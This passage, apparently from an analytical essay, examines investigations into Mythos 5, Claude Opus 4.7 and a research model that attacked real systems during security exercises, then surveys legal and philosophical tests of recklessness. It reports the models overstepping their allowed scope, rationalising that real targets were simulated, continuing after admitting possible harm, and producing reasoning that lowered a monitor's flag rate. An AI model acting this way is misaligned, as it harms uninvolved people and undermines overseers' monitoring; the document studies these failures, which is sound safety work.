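| Replayed it with an outright statement that the target was a live public system | The model never went ahead with its original plan |
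| Converted its activations into sentences | In 19% of the actions whose reasoning called the setting simulated, the sentences said it was real |

The 79% is a share of outputs and the 88% is a share of answers that admit a possibility, so neither is a credence. An agent that put the chance of real harm at 5% could honestly admit the possibility every time someone asked. Something like this may have happened. When Anthropic asked for a number at action 81, the model put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

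### Why did the copies and the original disagree?

The 79% and 1% figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies had to say whether an output was real, while the original model mentioned the matter only when it chose to. The copies also didn't see what came before each output, including the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was evidence that the output wasn't real, since an agent normally has good reason to believe what its operators tell it.

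The same output can look real to a copy and leave the agent reasonably unconvinced if they start with different credences. Suppose a real system is four times as likely as a simulated one to produce a particular output. A copy that starts with even odds will then be 80% sure that the system is real. An agent whose instructions have left it 99% sure of a simulation starts with odds of 1 to 99 on a real system, and the output raises them only to 4 to 99, a credence of about 4%.

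But the agent saw many outputs. If they were independent evidence, four would raise the odds to 256 to 99, a credence of about 72%, and a few more would bring it close to certainty. The outputs weren't fully independent, because a good enough simulation would look realistic every time. Anthropic pointed out in July that security exercises often include realistic details. So how much the agent should have changed its credence depends on how likely it was that someone had built a convincing copy of much of the internet for one exercise. It would be strange to be confident of that without checking, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never systematically tested it.

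The instruction also can't explain why the model's doubts faded. The model had the instruction from the start, so further evidence that the internet was real should have made it less confident that it was in a simulation. Instead, its acknowledgements fell from their peak of 88% to around 60%, stayed there until about action 170, and dropped to about 15% by action 250.

Two later changes in the rate of acknowledgements coincided with compaction, in which software replaces the long record of an agent's work with a summary so that the agent can carry on. After the first compaction, at about action 870, acknowledgements fell to nearly zero. After the second, at about action 1,690, they jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%. Compaction changes the text the model works from without adding new evidence about the internet, and a summary can turn a guess into a premise. AISI found this in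 its own incident, where the summary Mythos 5 worked from described real people with words such as "persona".

The early peak may also be high partly because of how Anthropic asked the question. In a separate experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from two points just before the model settled on its plan and added a question about whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Without any added evidence, only 10% of the answers acknowledged that they might. Anthropic warns that phrasing affected the answers, and that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed one.

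### Did it say less than it thought?

The private note is the most direct test of whether Mythos 5 was holding something back. Acknowledgements of possible harm doubled in these supposedly private answers, and Anthropic infers that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. But the company does not consider the effect large, and nearly three quarters of the private answers still denied any harm. Calling a note private may also hint that there is something to confess. It would be useful to ask for private answers in an exercise that really was sealed off. If admissions doubled there too, the cause would be the supposed privacy rather than a hidden belief.

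Anthropic also found that the model admitted harm slightly less often just after it had done something dangerous (13%) than after other actions (17%). This is weak evidence that it was excusing what it had just done.

The retreats are harder to explain innocently. People can honestly revise an estimate when they think again, so Anthropic goes a little too far in saying that when a model admits a 10% chance of harm and then says there is none, at least one of the answers can't be an honest report of its belief. But nothing about the internet had changed between the two answers. Someone had only asked the model to justify going ahead. An agent that was simply thinking again should sometimes have become more worried, and so stopped more than 7% of the time.

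The activations provide a little more evidence. Anthropic's tool for turning activations into sentences produced a clear statement that things were real in 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning described a simulation. The text the model was writing at those points contained no doubts about the simulation, so the tool wasn't just repeating it. A second tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word, found signs of words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves.

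The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one of the published descriptions, a "real" payment page had loaded. A page inside a simulation can be real in the sense that it works and isn't a placeholder, and that distinction would be useful to a model keeping track of what works. The 19% would be more informative if it were compared with how often the same signal appears in simulated exercises.

Anthropic found signs of rationalisation in the activations too, but in only 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. Some of the sentences the tool produced from the activations described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its setting was simulated, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Overall, Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

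### Evidence that changed its words but not its conduct

A model's answers may be poor evidence of its acting credence. To measure that credence more directly, Anthropic replayed the run from action 67, just as the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited the evidence to suggest either a real internet or a simulated one. The model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with either kind of evidence. In replays from action 58, the rate was higher but again did not clearly depend on the evidence. Edited replays can't perfectly reproduce the original test, and the model was continuing a course it had already begun, so these rates may differ from those in a fresh run.

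One explanation is that the new evidence changed what the model wrote and left its acting credence alone. Another is that the credence did rise, but not by enough to matter to the model. Suppose completing the exercise is worth *G* to an agent, harming real outsiders loses it *L*, and its credence that they are real is *p*. As in the storage volume case, the agent should go ahead whenever

*pL* < *G*

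If the added evidence raised *p* to 50% and the agent still went ahead, then *L* must be less than twice *G*. If it stops when it is certain the outsiders are real, *L* must be more than *G*. Such an agent would have a single credence that responded properly to evidence, and would regard harming strangers as less than twice as bad as failing a test.

The model's response to an outright statement fits this account. Anthropic added a line to the latest tool output saying that the target was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never tried to publish its software by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. But the line directly denied the model's own explanation, that the target was a replica, so the result fits equally well with a model that calls anything simulated until it is explicitly told otherwise.

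The timing of a reminder mattered as well as its clarity. In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one of its own turns came after the reminder, and in 40% when three did. Without a reminder it never stopped. The model's own recent activity seems to have weakened the reminder's influence, even though the text was still there for it to consult. Anthropic suspects that the same momentum affected how the model read evidence.

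Mythos 5 also wrote five times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. None of these remarks came while it was considering a harmful action. They could reflect indifference to whether the environment was real, but they may also be sensible comments about ordinary technical steps.

### Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real

Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It did not describe the company as simulated. When Anthropic paused its run and asked whether this was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the system.

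Anthropic also had the model divide its confidence among three descriptions of the target. On average it gave 27% to a system built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to a real company unconnected to the exercise. These figures, unlike most of those for Mythos 5, are stated credences. An unconnected company would not have given permission, so a model with these credences should have been at most about 75% confident that it had permission, but in one published exchange it said 95%.

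Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model conceded every time that the permission did not. The question was leading because it also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might concede the point regardless of what it believed.

Opus 4.7's conduct is better evidence. In unedited replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years lowered the rate only to 67%. A notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than tampering. A note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero. So the belief that guided the attack was about permission, but the model's reasoning questioned who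 owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

Measuring only whether Opus 4.7 thought its target was real would have shown that its reasoning, its answers and the facts all agreed, because the problem lay in a different claim. Mythos 5 also relied on more than one such claim when Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents. It did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In about three quarters of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real. Nothing in these tests was real, so the model's conclusion was correct even where its reasons were bad.

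### The research model, which checked and got it wrong

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its assigned target partway through an exercise and searched for it. Unlike Mythos 5, it investigated at length whether the internet it had reached was real. Security certificates matched genuine ones, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

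In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign of a real system, 38% as a sign of a simulation, and most of the rest as ambiguous. A separate copy of the model, shown the pieces of evidence one at a time, judged 66% of them to be signs of a real system. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original error wasn't just bad luck.

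The measures of this model's belief mostly agreed, roughly as we would expect if it had made a sincere mistake. While it was weighing whether its targets were real, its answers to Anthropic varied. Once it had decided that it was in a replica, it nearly always answered that they were not real. Much later, it came across the name of a real company, declared the system out of bounds and stopped, and its answers changed at the same point. The activations behind its reasoning showed no sign of hidden doubts, except during one stretch when it seemed to be looking for reasons to continue.

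In July Anthropic had taken some comfort in the model's stopping by itself. In replays that started from the moment the model recognised the company, however, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never did when Anthropic began it with a statement that the environment was simulated. For this model, then, statements in its reasoning about whether the environment was real strongly affected its actions.

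The model also seems to have wanted to stop, or at least to have stopped readily when allowed. In some replays, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken exercise without penalty. It then gave up every time soon after it lost its target. In replays that started from the point where it had debated whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic has not yet examined closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task when the target became unreachable, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times before the run ended.

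But a model can be both sincere and biased. When Anthropic showed the research model only clear evidence of a real internet, the model never attacked, and always looked for another target that might be simulated. When Anthropic asked the model whether it would take its next step if it knew the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or after narrowing what it planned to do.

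### The same gap in AISI's tests

The AISI incident provides a check on these results, because a different team investigated it with different experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. In the worst run, it targeted a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test, while claiming that the maintainer was simulated.

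Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that moment without internet access. They added as many as 16 statements to the summary of the model's work so far, suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then gave the model this summary and either let it resume its task or asked it about the maintainer. Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. When it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 statements.

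This comparison is closer to an access table than anything in Anthropic's assessment. A fresh copy that sees one tool output lacks the agent's history, whereas here both branches start from the same summary and differ only in whether the model answers a question or continues the task.

Five models besides Mythos 5, including two from OpenAI, showed the same gap: they often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. The finding depends on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The exercises were also simulations, and if a model suspected this while it worked, it would have had a better reason to continue than the one in the summary.

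One of AISI's results seems to conflict with Anthropic's. Adding a section that told the model not to attack stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs, whereas Anthropic's outright statement stopped the original plan every time. The position of the text and the number of turns may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output and followed the model for a few turns, while AISI put its warning in a summary and allowed up to 50 turns, which left far more time for momentum to build.

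### Fragmented, shifting, rationalising or trained to expect a simulation?

On the fragmented view, Mythos 5 had a high credence that its targets were real, which guided its answers, and a low one, which guided its work. AISI's two branches fit this view well, but the original run doesn't, at least if the access condition is simply that someone asks. Anthropic paused that run and asked the model many times, and for most of the run it answered that nothing was real. Its doubts came back in fresh copies, which had none of its history, and to some extent after the second compaction. So if there were two fragments, what separated them was probably how much of its own earlier reasoning the model was working from. Researchers can identify that condition in advance, as they must for Elga and Rayo's theory to explain anything, but it also makes the second fragment hard to distinguish from an ordinary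 change of mind.

Perhaps the model had a single credence that changed, so that it took the possibility of real harm seriously at first and gradually became sure that everything was simulated. That would explain why its answers and its reasoning largely agreed by the time it published the software. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar drift. When they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 additions in its summary. But this account doesn't explain why the credence changed, since the evidence was pointing the other way. It also fits poorly with AISI's main result, because the model's answers and conduct already diverged when it began from a new summary. The model could still have had a single credence if it cared little about the harm, or if its values as well as its beliefs differed between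 answering and working. Järviniemi and colleagues raise a related possibility, that the training meant to make the model behave well worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks.

Rationalisation would explain the model's mistakes. If its drive to finish its task influenced what it concluded, its mistakes should favour continuing, and they did. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 plainly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects do too. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The arguments could also persuade a monitoring system. When Anthropic tested one on the original incident,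 the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions with the model's reasoning included, but about 50% with it removed.

A person who rationalises may sincerely believe the convenient conclusion, or may use it as an excuse while knowing it is wrong. The private answers, the retreats and the activation readings are evidence that the models used excuses they didn't believe, but each is either small or open to another explanation. The evidence for some kind of bias is much stronger.

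The bias could come from training rather than from a wish to finish the task. Developers train these models in many simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Models sometimes do this even in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was simulated, and it was right that it was simulated. An agent that had learned to expect simulations would also make mistakes in only one direction, so the 15 one-sided arguments don't by themselves show rationalisation.

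Three findings count against this as the whole explanation. First, fresh copies of Mythos 5, which had been through the same training, judged most of the outputs to be real, so any such expectation must depend heavily on context. Second, the excuses became less common over the course of Mythos 5's training, which would be unexpected if training had been steadily rewarding them. Third, the models could justify continuing without concluding that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but concluded that it had permission, and Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the infrastructure was real but concluded that the people were bots.

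The most plausible account is that Mythos 5 started with a strong expectation that it was in a simulation, which the instructions alone could justify, and was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task. If so, its credence shifted during the run, but not because of the evidence. AISI's tests give some reason to think that its credence also varied with what it was doing. Anthropic has not found a definite root cause. More training on situations where the right response is to accept failure reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5 from an average of 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, but such training might weaken either the expectation of a simulation or the drive to finish the task.

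Researchers could tell those two explanations apart by making "real" the convenient answer. For example, an agent might be allowed to complete its task only if a customer's request is genuine, and have to stop if it is a test. An agent that has merely learned to expect simulations will still err towards calling the request a test, whereas one that rationalises will start finding reasons to think the customer is real.

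## How aware of a risk must an agent be to count as reckless?

American and English criminal law now both start from the idea that a reckless person was aware of a risk and took it anyway. But awareness can be faint, and a person can know of a danger without thinking of it. Criminal courts dealt with such divided states of mind in people long before anyone looked for them in AI models, and the law still has not fully settled how much awareness is enough. Philosophers also disagree about whether blame requires conscious thought.

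### The Model Penal Code's test

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The risk can concern present facts as well as future harms, so a hunter can be reckless about whether the shape in the bushes is a person.

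To "consciously disregard" a risk, the hunter has to be aware of it and shoot anyway. He need not want to hurt anyone or think that harm is likely, and he may sincerely hope that the shape is a deer. If he is practically certain that the shot will kill someone, he acts knowingly, which the Code treats as a more serious kind of culpability.

The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk, and a sensible figure would depend on the harm. A roofer who throws broken tiles into the street might have a 1% chance of hitting someone with each throw. Most people would call that substantial, because a falling tile can kill. Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends on the reasons for taking it. The roofer has a weak reason, since throwing the tiles only saves a few trips down the ladder. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's reporter, who said that a surgeon may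 create even a substantial risk without being reckless. A very dangerous operation can be the right choice for a patient who would otherwise die.

It is less clear what the roofer must be aware of. Suppose he knows that a tile could hit someone but thinks that saving time is a good enough reason to throw it. That can't excuse him, or people could escape blame by having low standards. But if he sincerely puts the chance at one in a billion, he is aware of a risk, but arguably not of a substantial one. Simons (2022) raises this question in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, and also asks how conscious the awareness must be and whether "latent" knowledge counts.

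### English law from Cunningham to R v G

In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a thief tore a gas meter off a wall to steal the money inside, and the escaping gas injured a sleeping woman. The statute required that he had acted "maliciously", which the trial judge told the jury meant wickedly. The appeal court quashed the conviction. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions*, the court held that defendants must have realised that they might cause that kind of harm and taken the risk anyway. A thief may be wicked without realising that he might harm someone in this way.

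The *Criminal Damage Act 1971* made it an offence to damage other people's property intentionally or recklessly, and courts at first gave "reckless" the meaning from *Cunningham*. In *R v Stephenson* (1979), a homeless man with schizophrenia lit a fire in the side of a haystack to keep warm, and the whole stack burned. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because his illness might have prevented him from realising the danger.

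The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, changed the test in *Caldwell* (1981). Caldwell had got drunk and set fire to the hotel where he worked while guests were inside. He said it had never crossed his mind that he might endanger them. Lord Diplock held that a person is reckless if they create an obvious risk and either recognise it and go ahead or give it no thought. According to Crosby's *Recklessness* (2008), Diplock thought that someone too drunk or angry to notice a danger was no less blameworthy than someone who noticed it and carried on. He also thought it unrealistic to ask jurors to distinguish the two, since they would have to analyse the defendant's passing thoughts in detail.

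The new test had a gap. A person who considered a risk and wrongly decided that there was none was apparently not reckless, because he had given the risk some thought but had not recognised it. One defendant, who broke a shop window by aiming a martial arts kick close to it, argued that he fell within this gap. The court held that he did not, because he believed only that he had made the risk as small as he could.

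A more serious problem was that "obvious" meant obvious to an ordinary prudent adult. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a 14-year-old girl with learning difficulties poured white spirit on the floor of a shed and lit it. The magistrates acquitted her, but a higher court held that she was reckless, although she might not have seen the danger even if she had stopped to think.

The case that ended the *Caldwell* test involved two boys aged 11 and 12. They set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire caused about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread. The jury convicted them because the judge had to tell jurors to make no allowance for the boys' age.

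In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords allowed their appeal and overruled *Caldwell*. *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a set of Law Gazette law reports that includes the case, summarises the court's reasons. Parliament had replaced "malicious" with "reckless" in 1971 to modernise the language, not to change the mental state that the prosecution had to prove. A conviction for a serious crime should require a culpable state of mind. People who genuinely do not perceive a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but they are not clearly blameworthy for taking it unless they made themselves drunk. It was also unjust to convict anyone, least of all a child, because of what somebody else would have noticed.

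Since then, a person has counted as reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances they know about. Unlike the Model Penal Code, this test does not require the risk to be substantial. The Victorian Law Reform Commission explains that English courts treat the degree of risk as part of whether taking it was reasonable.

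Crosby thinks *R v G* went too far. People who never consider how their actions affect others may be more callous than those who consider it and hesitate, but only the second group are reckless under the new test. Crosby would ask whether the defendant could have noticed the risk, and if so, why they did not. That test would still acquit the two boys. It would convict a man whose rage had stopped him from thinking, because we expect adults to control their tempers. But courts would have to decide which reasons for not thinking are bad enough, and the critics of *Caldwell* whom Crosby cites disagreed about excitement, exhaustion, shock and worry.

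### Closing one's mind to the obvious

Even a test based on awareness has to deal with people who seem to avoid becoming aware. In January 1975, Daryl Parker fell asleep on the last train home, missed his stop, had to pay an extra fare, and then couldn't reach a taxi company from a phone box. He slammed the handset down twice, and part of the telephone broke. The Court of Appeal's *R v Parker (Daryl)* (1976) records his evidence that he was just reacting to his frustration and that it had not occurred to him that he might damage the telephone.

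The court upheld Parker's conviction in a decision reported in 1977. It reasoned that if he did not foresee the damage, he was deliberately closing his mind to the obvious. In *Stephenson*, the court explained that knowledge of the risk must have entered the defendant's mind, even if he then suppressed it or drove it out.

On this explanation, closing one's mind to a risk still involves awareness, because nobody can suppress a thought they never had. But Parker may never have had the thought. Crosby suspects that the court convicted him because anyone with ordinary abilities would have seen the risk, which would in effect be an objective test. Another legal scholar, D. J. Birch, adds that if Parker thought "this might break" only when his arm was already moving, he could not have acted on the thought, and would hardly be more to blame than someone who never had it.

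After *R v G*, a person who closes his mind to a risk can still be reckless. Mark Booth ran across a street in Pembroke without looking, after drinking and taking drugs, and did £517 of damage to a car. The magistrates found that he was aware of the risks but had closed his mind to them. His lawyer argued that these findings were inconsistent, and that someone crossing a road thinks about his own safety, not about damage to cars. The High Court rejected both arguments in *Booth v Crown Prosecution Service* (2006). It held that a person must realise a risk exists before he can close his mind to it, and that a person who is aware he might collide with a car is aware he might damage it.

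The second point makes recklessness easier to prove, because it lets a court infer awareness of one risk from awareness of another. That inference seems fair from a collision to a dent, but it can't hold for every consequence. A collision can also start a fire or make a surgeon late for an operation, and few people would say Booth was aware of those risks just because they follow from the one he had in mind.

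### Knowing without thinking

Someone who has driven for twenty years knows that careless overtaking can kill, but he may be thinking about dinner while he overtakes. Crosby quotes a judge in *R v Murphy* (1980), a case about reckless driving, who held that a driver's knowledge could include what is "stored in the brain and available if called upon". Glanville Williams, one of the main defenders of the awareness test, similarly thought that knowledge of a risk includes information a person can call to mind at will, or almost at will, and that the law does not require a conscious thought at the moment of acting.

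Philosophers call a belief occurrent if the person has it in mind at the time, and dispositional, or stored, if the person isn't thinking of it but would draw on it in suitable conditions. Michael Zimmerman argues in "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997) that blame must begin with an occurrent belief. He thinks people are directly to blame for an act only if their belief that it is wrong plays a part in their reasons for acting. A belief they aren't thinking of can't play that part, because they can't intend to follow it or to ignore it.

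An example from George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) shows the appeal of this argument. Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She expects to be gone for a moment, but a dispute at the school distracts her and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She knew all along that the dog was in the car. But she never chose to leave it there for so long, and she could not have chosen to remember it, because to make that choice she would have needed to be thinking of the dog already.

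Zimmerman's condition is stricter than the law's in that it requires a belief that the act is wrong. Under the Code, a reckless person only has to be aware of the risk and need not know that taking it is illegal. But the argument about reasons still applies to risk. If Alessandra isn't thinking about the danger, it is hard to see how she could be disregarding it.

One objection is that stored beliefs can be among a person's reasons. Drivers stop at red lights without thinking that red means stop, yet that belief is surely part of why they stop. This helps with the man who is overtaking if he checks the gap and keeps a hand near the horn, because his knowledge of the danger is already shaping how he drives. It does not help with Alessandra, who would have gone back to the car if her knowledge about the dog had been guiding her.

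Neil Levy sets about the same threshold in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He thinks the important facts must be guiding what people do and be easy for them to bring to mind, though they need not already have them in mind. A fact is easy to bring to mind if a wide range of ordinary cues would be enough, so one that only a lucky reminder would bring back doesn't qualify. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the information has to be available in many rows of a person's access table, including the row they are in.

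Levy's argument for this condition relies on a theory that conscious information is available to many parts of the mind at once, so a person can check it against their other beliefs and values. When information guides behaviour without being available in this way, the behaviour is less flexible and doesn't express what the person as a whole cares about. One of Levy's examples is Kenneth Parks, who drove to his in-laws' home and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. Although Parks could steer a car, he could not consider what he was doing.

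Those who think a stored belief can be enough often start from what people's lapses show about them. Antony Duff describes a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he forgets about it while drinking with friends. The bride would be right to conclude that he didn't care much about marrying her. Crosby quotes Duff as saying that some failures to notice a danger show "the same indifference or disregard" as deliberately taking the risk. On this view, the person had the knowledge but didn't use it because they lacked concern.

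But many lapses don't come from a lack of concern. People forget things they care about very much when they are interrupted or their routine changes, and Alessandra may love her dog. Duff can accept this, because he says only that *some* failures show indifference. A court would then need a way to tell which ones do. Birch suggests asking whether the defendant would have acted the same way if they had noticed the risk. Alessandra would have run back to the car, whereas a man who smashes up a phone box in a rage might have carried on. This question is hard to answer from a single incident, and it makes people's guilt depend partly on what they would have done in a situation that never arose.

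Williams objected that a blank mind is not a state of mind. Lord Keith replied in *R v Reid* (1992) that what is absent from someone's mind is as much part of its state as what is present. Even if he is right, that does not show that the absent thought was one of the person's reasons for acting. Duff's view is a plausible account of what we may resent in people, but under *R v G* the law punishes recklessness for a different reason, which is that the defendant chose to take a known risk. That reason applies most clearly when a stored belief about the risk is already guiding the person, and least clearly when they have forgotten it.

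### Sensing danger without naming it

A driver who is late for work overtakes on a blind bend. He thinks "this is stupid" but accelerates anyway, without picturing an oncoming car or thinking about anyone dying. Kimberly Ferzan calls people like him opaquely reckless in *Opaque Recklessness* (2001), because they know they are doing something dangerous but don't think through why.

If the law requires a conscious thought about the particular harm, this driver may not count as reckless. Ferzan argues that he is still culpable, because he chooses to do something he knows is dangerous. The threat of punishment could also deter him, since he knows enough to decide against it. The thought "this is stupid" is shorthand for what he has long known about blind bends, which he could explain if a passenger asked.

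Opaque recklessness matters to Ferzan because she otherwise takes a strict view of awareness. In a book she later wrote with Larry Alexander, which Simons reviews in *Retributivism Refined*, they argue that punishment should always require conscious awareness of a risk. That principle alone might excuse many dangerous drivers. The category of opaque recklessness lets her count the driver's vague thought as awareness without calling people reckless whenever they have relevant knowledge in memory.

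However, a vague sense of danger can be about the wrong thing. The driver might mean that the police could catch him, or that he could scratch his own car. A feeling of danger also need not involve any belief about the risk, since nervous passengers feel that flying is dangerous even while they believe it is safe. We can find out what the driver was worried about by considering what would have reassured him. He was worried about a crash if a sign saying that the road ahead was closed to oncoming traffic would have been enough, and about a fine if only the absence of police would have been.

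The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that under English law, a person accused of inflicting serious injury need only have foreseen some physical harm. The driver who sensed that someone could get hurt would meet that standard, even if he had no idea how.

### Wilful blindness

Some people suspect the truth and take care not to confirm it. In the leading American case on this, SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began to supply the American market.

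Pentalpha was liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent only if it knew they would be infringing one, and it said it had not known. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that wilful blindness counted as knowledge for this purpose. Wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The justices could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

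The justices set the standard for wilful blindness above recklessness. A lower court had ruled against Pentalpha because it was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, and the Supreme Court thought that standard too low. A company that saw a 20% chance of a patent and didn't check might be reckless, but it would not be wilfully blind. The doctrine matters where the law requires knowledge. Prosecutors rarely need it to prove recklessness, because anyone who is wilfully blind to a danger already suspects it.

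Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a law to people it doesn't cover just because they seem equally bad. A person can believe that something is highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. The Model Penal Code allows for this by treating awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge unless the person "actually believes that it does not exist", but the two requirements in *Global-Tech* contain no such exception.

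Kennedy also doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge. A lawyer who helps a client lie in court does something seriously wrong. It is less obvious that a lawyer does equal wrong by not asking questions that might reveal the client is lying. Kennedy suggested that this might depend on the lawyer's reasons for not asking.

Alexander Sarch develops an answer to this question in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He agrees with Kennedy that wilfully blind people lack knowledge, and thinks that the law in effect pretends otherwise. The pretence is fair only if they are at least as culpable as people who do the same thing knowingly. Sarch finds two sources of culpability in wilful blindness. One is going ahead despite the suspicion, and the other is failing in a duty to find out. Roughly, wilful blindness is as bad as knowledge when

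culpability for acting on a suspicion + culpability for failing to find out ≥ culpability for acting with knowledge

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but comparing them helps with particular cases. Suppose a courier is fairly sure that the unlocked suitcase he is carrying contains drugs, and he leaves it shut so that he can deny knowing. He could have checked in seconds and had no good reason not to, so the second term is large and he may well be as culpable as a courier who looked. A defence lawyer who avoids some questions to represent clients without prejudging them may have little or no duty to ask. In that case the second term is close to zero, and the lawyer is less culpable than one who knows.

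David Luban, whom Kennedy cites, gives another reason to doubt that avoiding the truth is always as culpable as knowing it. Some people avoid the truth because they intend to go ahead regardless and want an excuse. Others avoid it because they know they would feel bound to stop if they found out. Luban thinks the second kind are less culpable than people who act with full knowledge, because they have enough conscience for the truth to stop them. But they also use their ignorance to evade that conscience, which counts against them.

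### Self-deception

Unlike a wilfully blind person, who keeps the suspicion and avoids the evidence, a self-deceived person gets rid of the suspicion. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and he has doubts about its safety. He overcomes them by reminding himself that it has survived many storms and by trusting in Providence. He sincerely believes that the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks and he collects the insurance.

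Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Under the test in *R v G*, however, a man who sincerely believes there is no risk when the ship sails is not reckless at that moment. The Code's exception for people who actually believe that a fact does not exist would also protect him if his offence required knowledge.

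Whether the shipowner was still aware of the risk depends on what happened to his doubts. Donald Davidson thought that self-deceivers keep the belief they are trying to avoid, in a separate part of the mind. On that view, the shipowner would still believe that the ship might sink, and a court could treat him like a man who has driven a risk out of his mind. Alfred Mele thinks that in most self-deception, people's wishes bias how they search for and weigh evidence, and they end up with only the comforting belief. If that happened to the shipowner, he was no longer aware of the risk when the ship sailed.

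The shipowner can still be to blame for talking himself out of his doubts, because he was aware at the time that the ship might be unsafe and that he could have it inspected. This earlier fault resembles recklessness about the passengers' lives, although the ship had not yet sailed.

### Blame for an earlier choice

Philosophers call this move tracing. It explains how something people did earlier can make them blameworthy for harm they didn't foresee when they caused it. Drunkenness is the most familiar legal example. In *R v G*, the court made an exception for people who fail to see a risk because they have made themselves drunk. Under the Code, it makes no difference that drunk defendants were unaware of a risk if they would have been aware of it when sober.

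These rules go further than tracing would justify. A man who starts drinking at six may know that he will become clumsy and bad-tempered, but he probably has no idea that he will set fire to a hotel at midnight. If his blame for the fire comes from his choice to drink, it should depend on what he could foresee when he made that choice. The rules instead treat him as if he had been aware of the risk when he set the fire.

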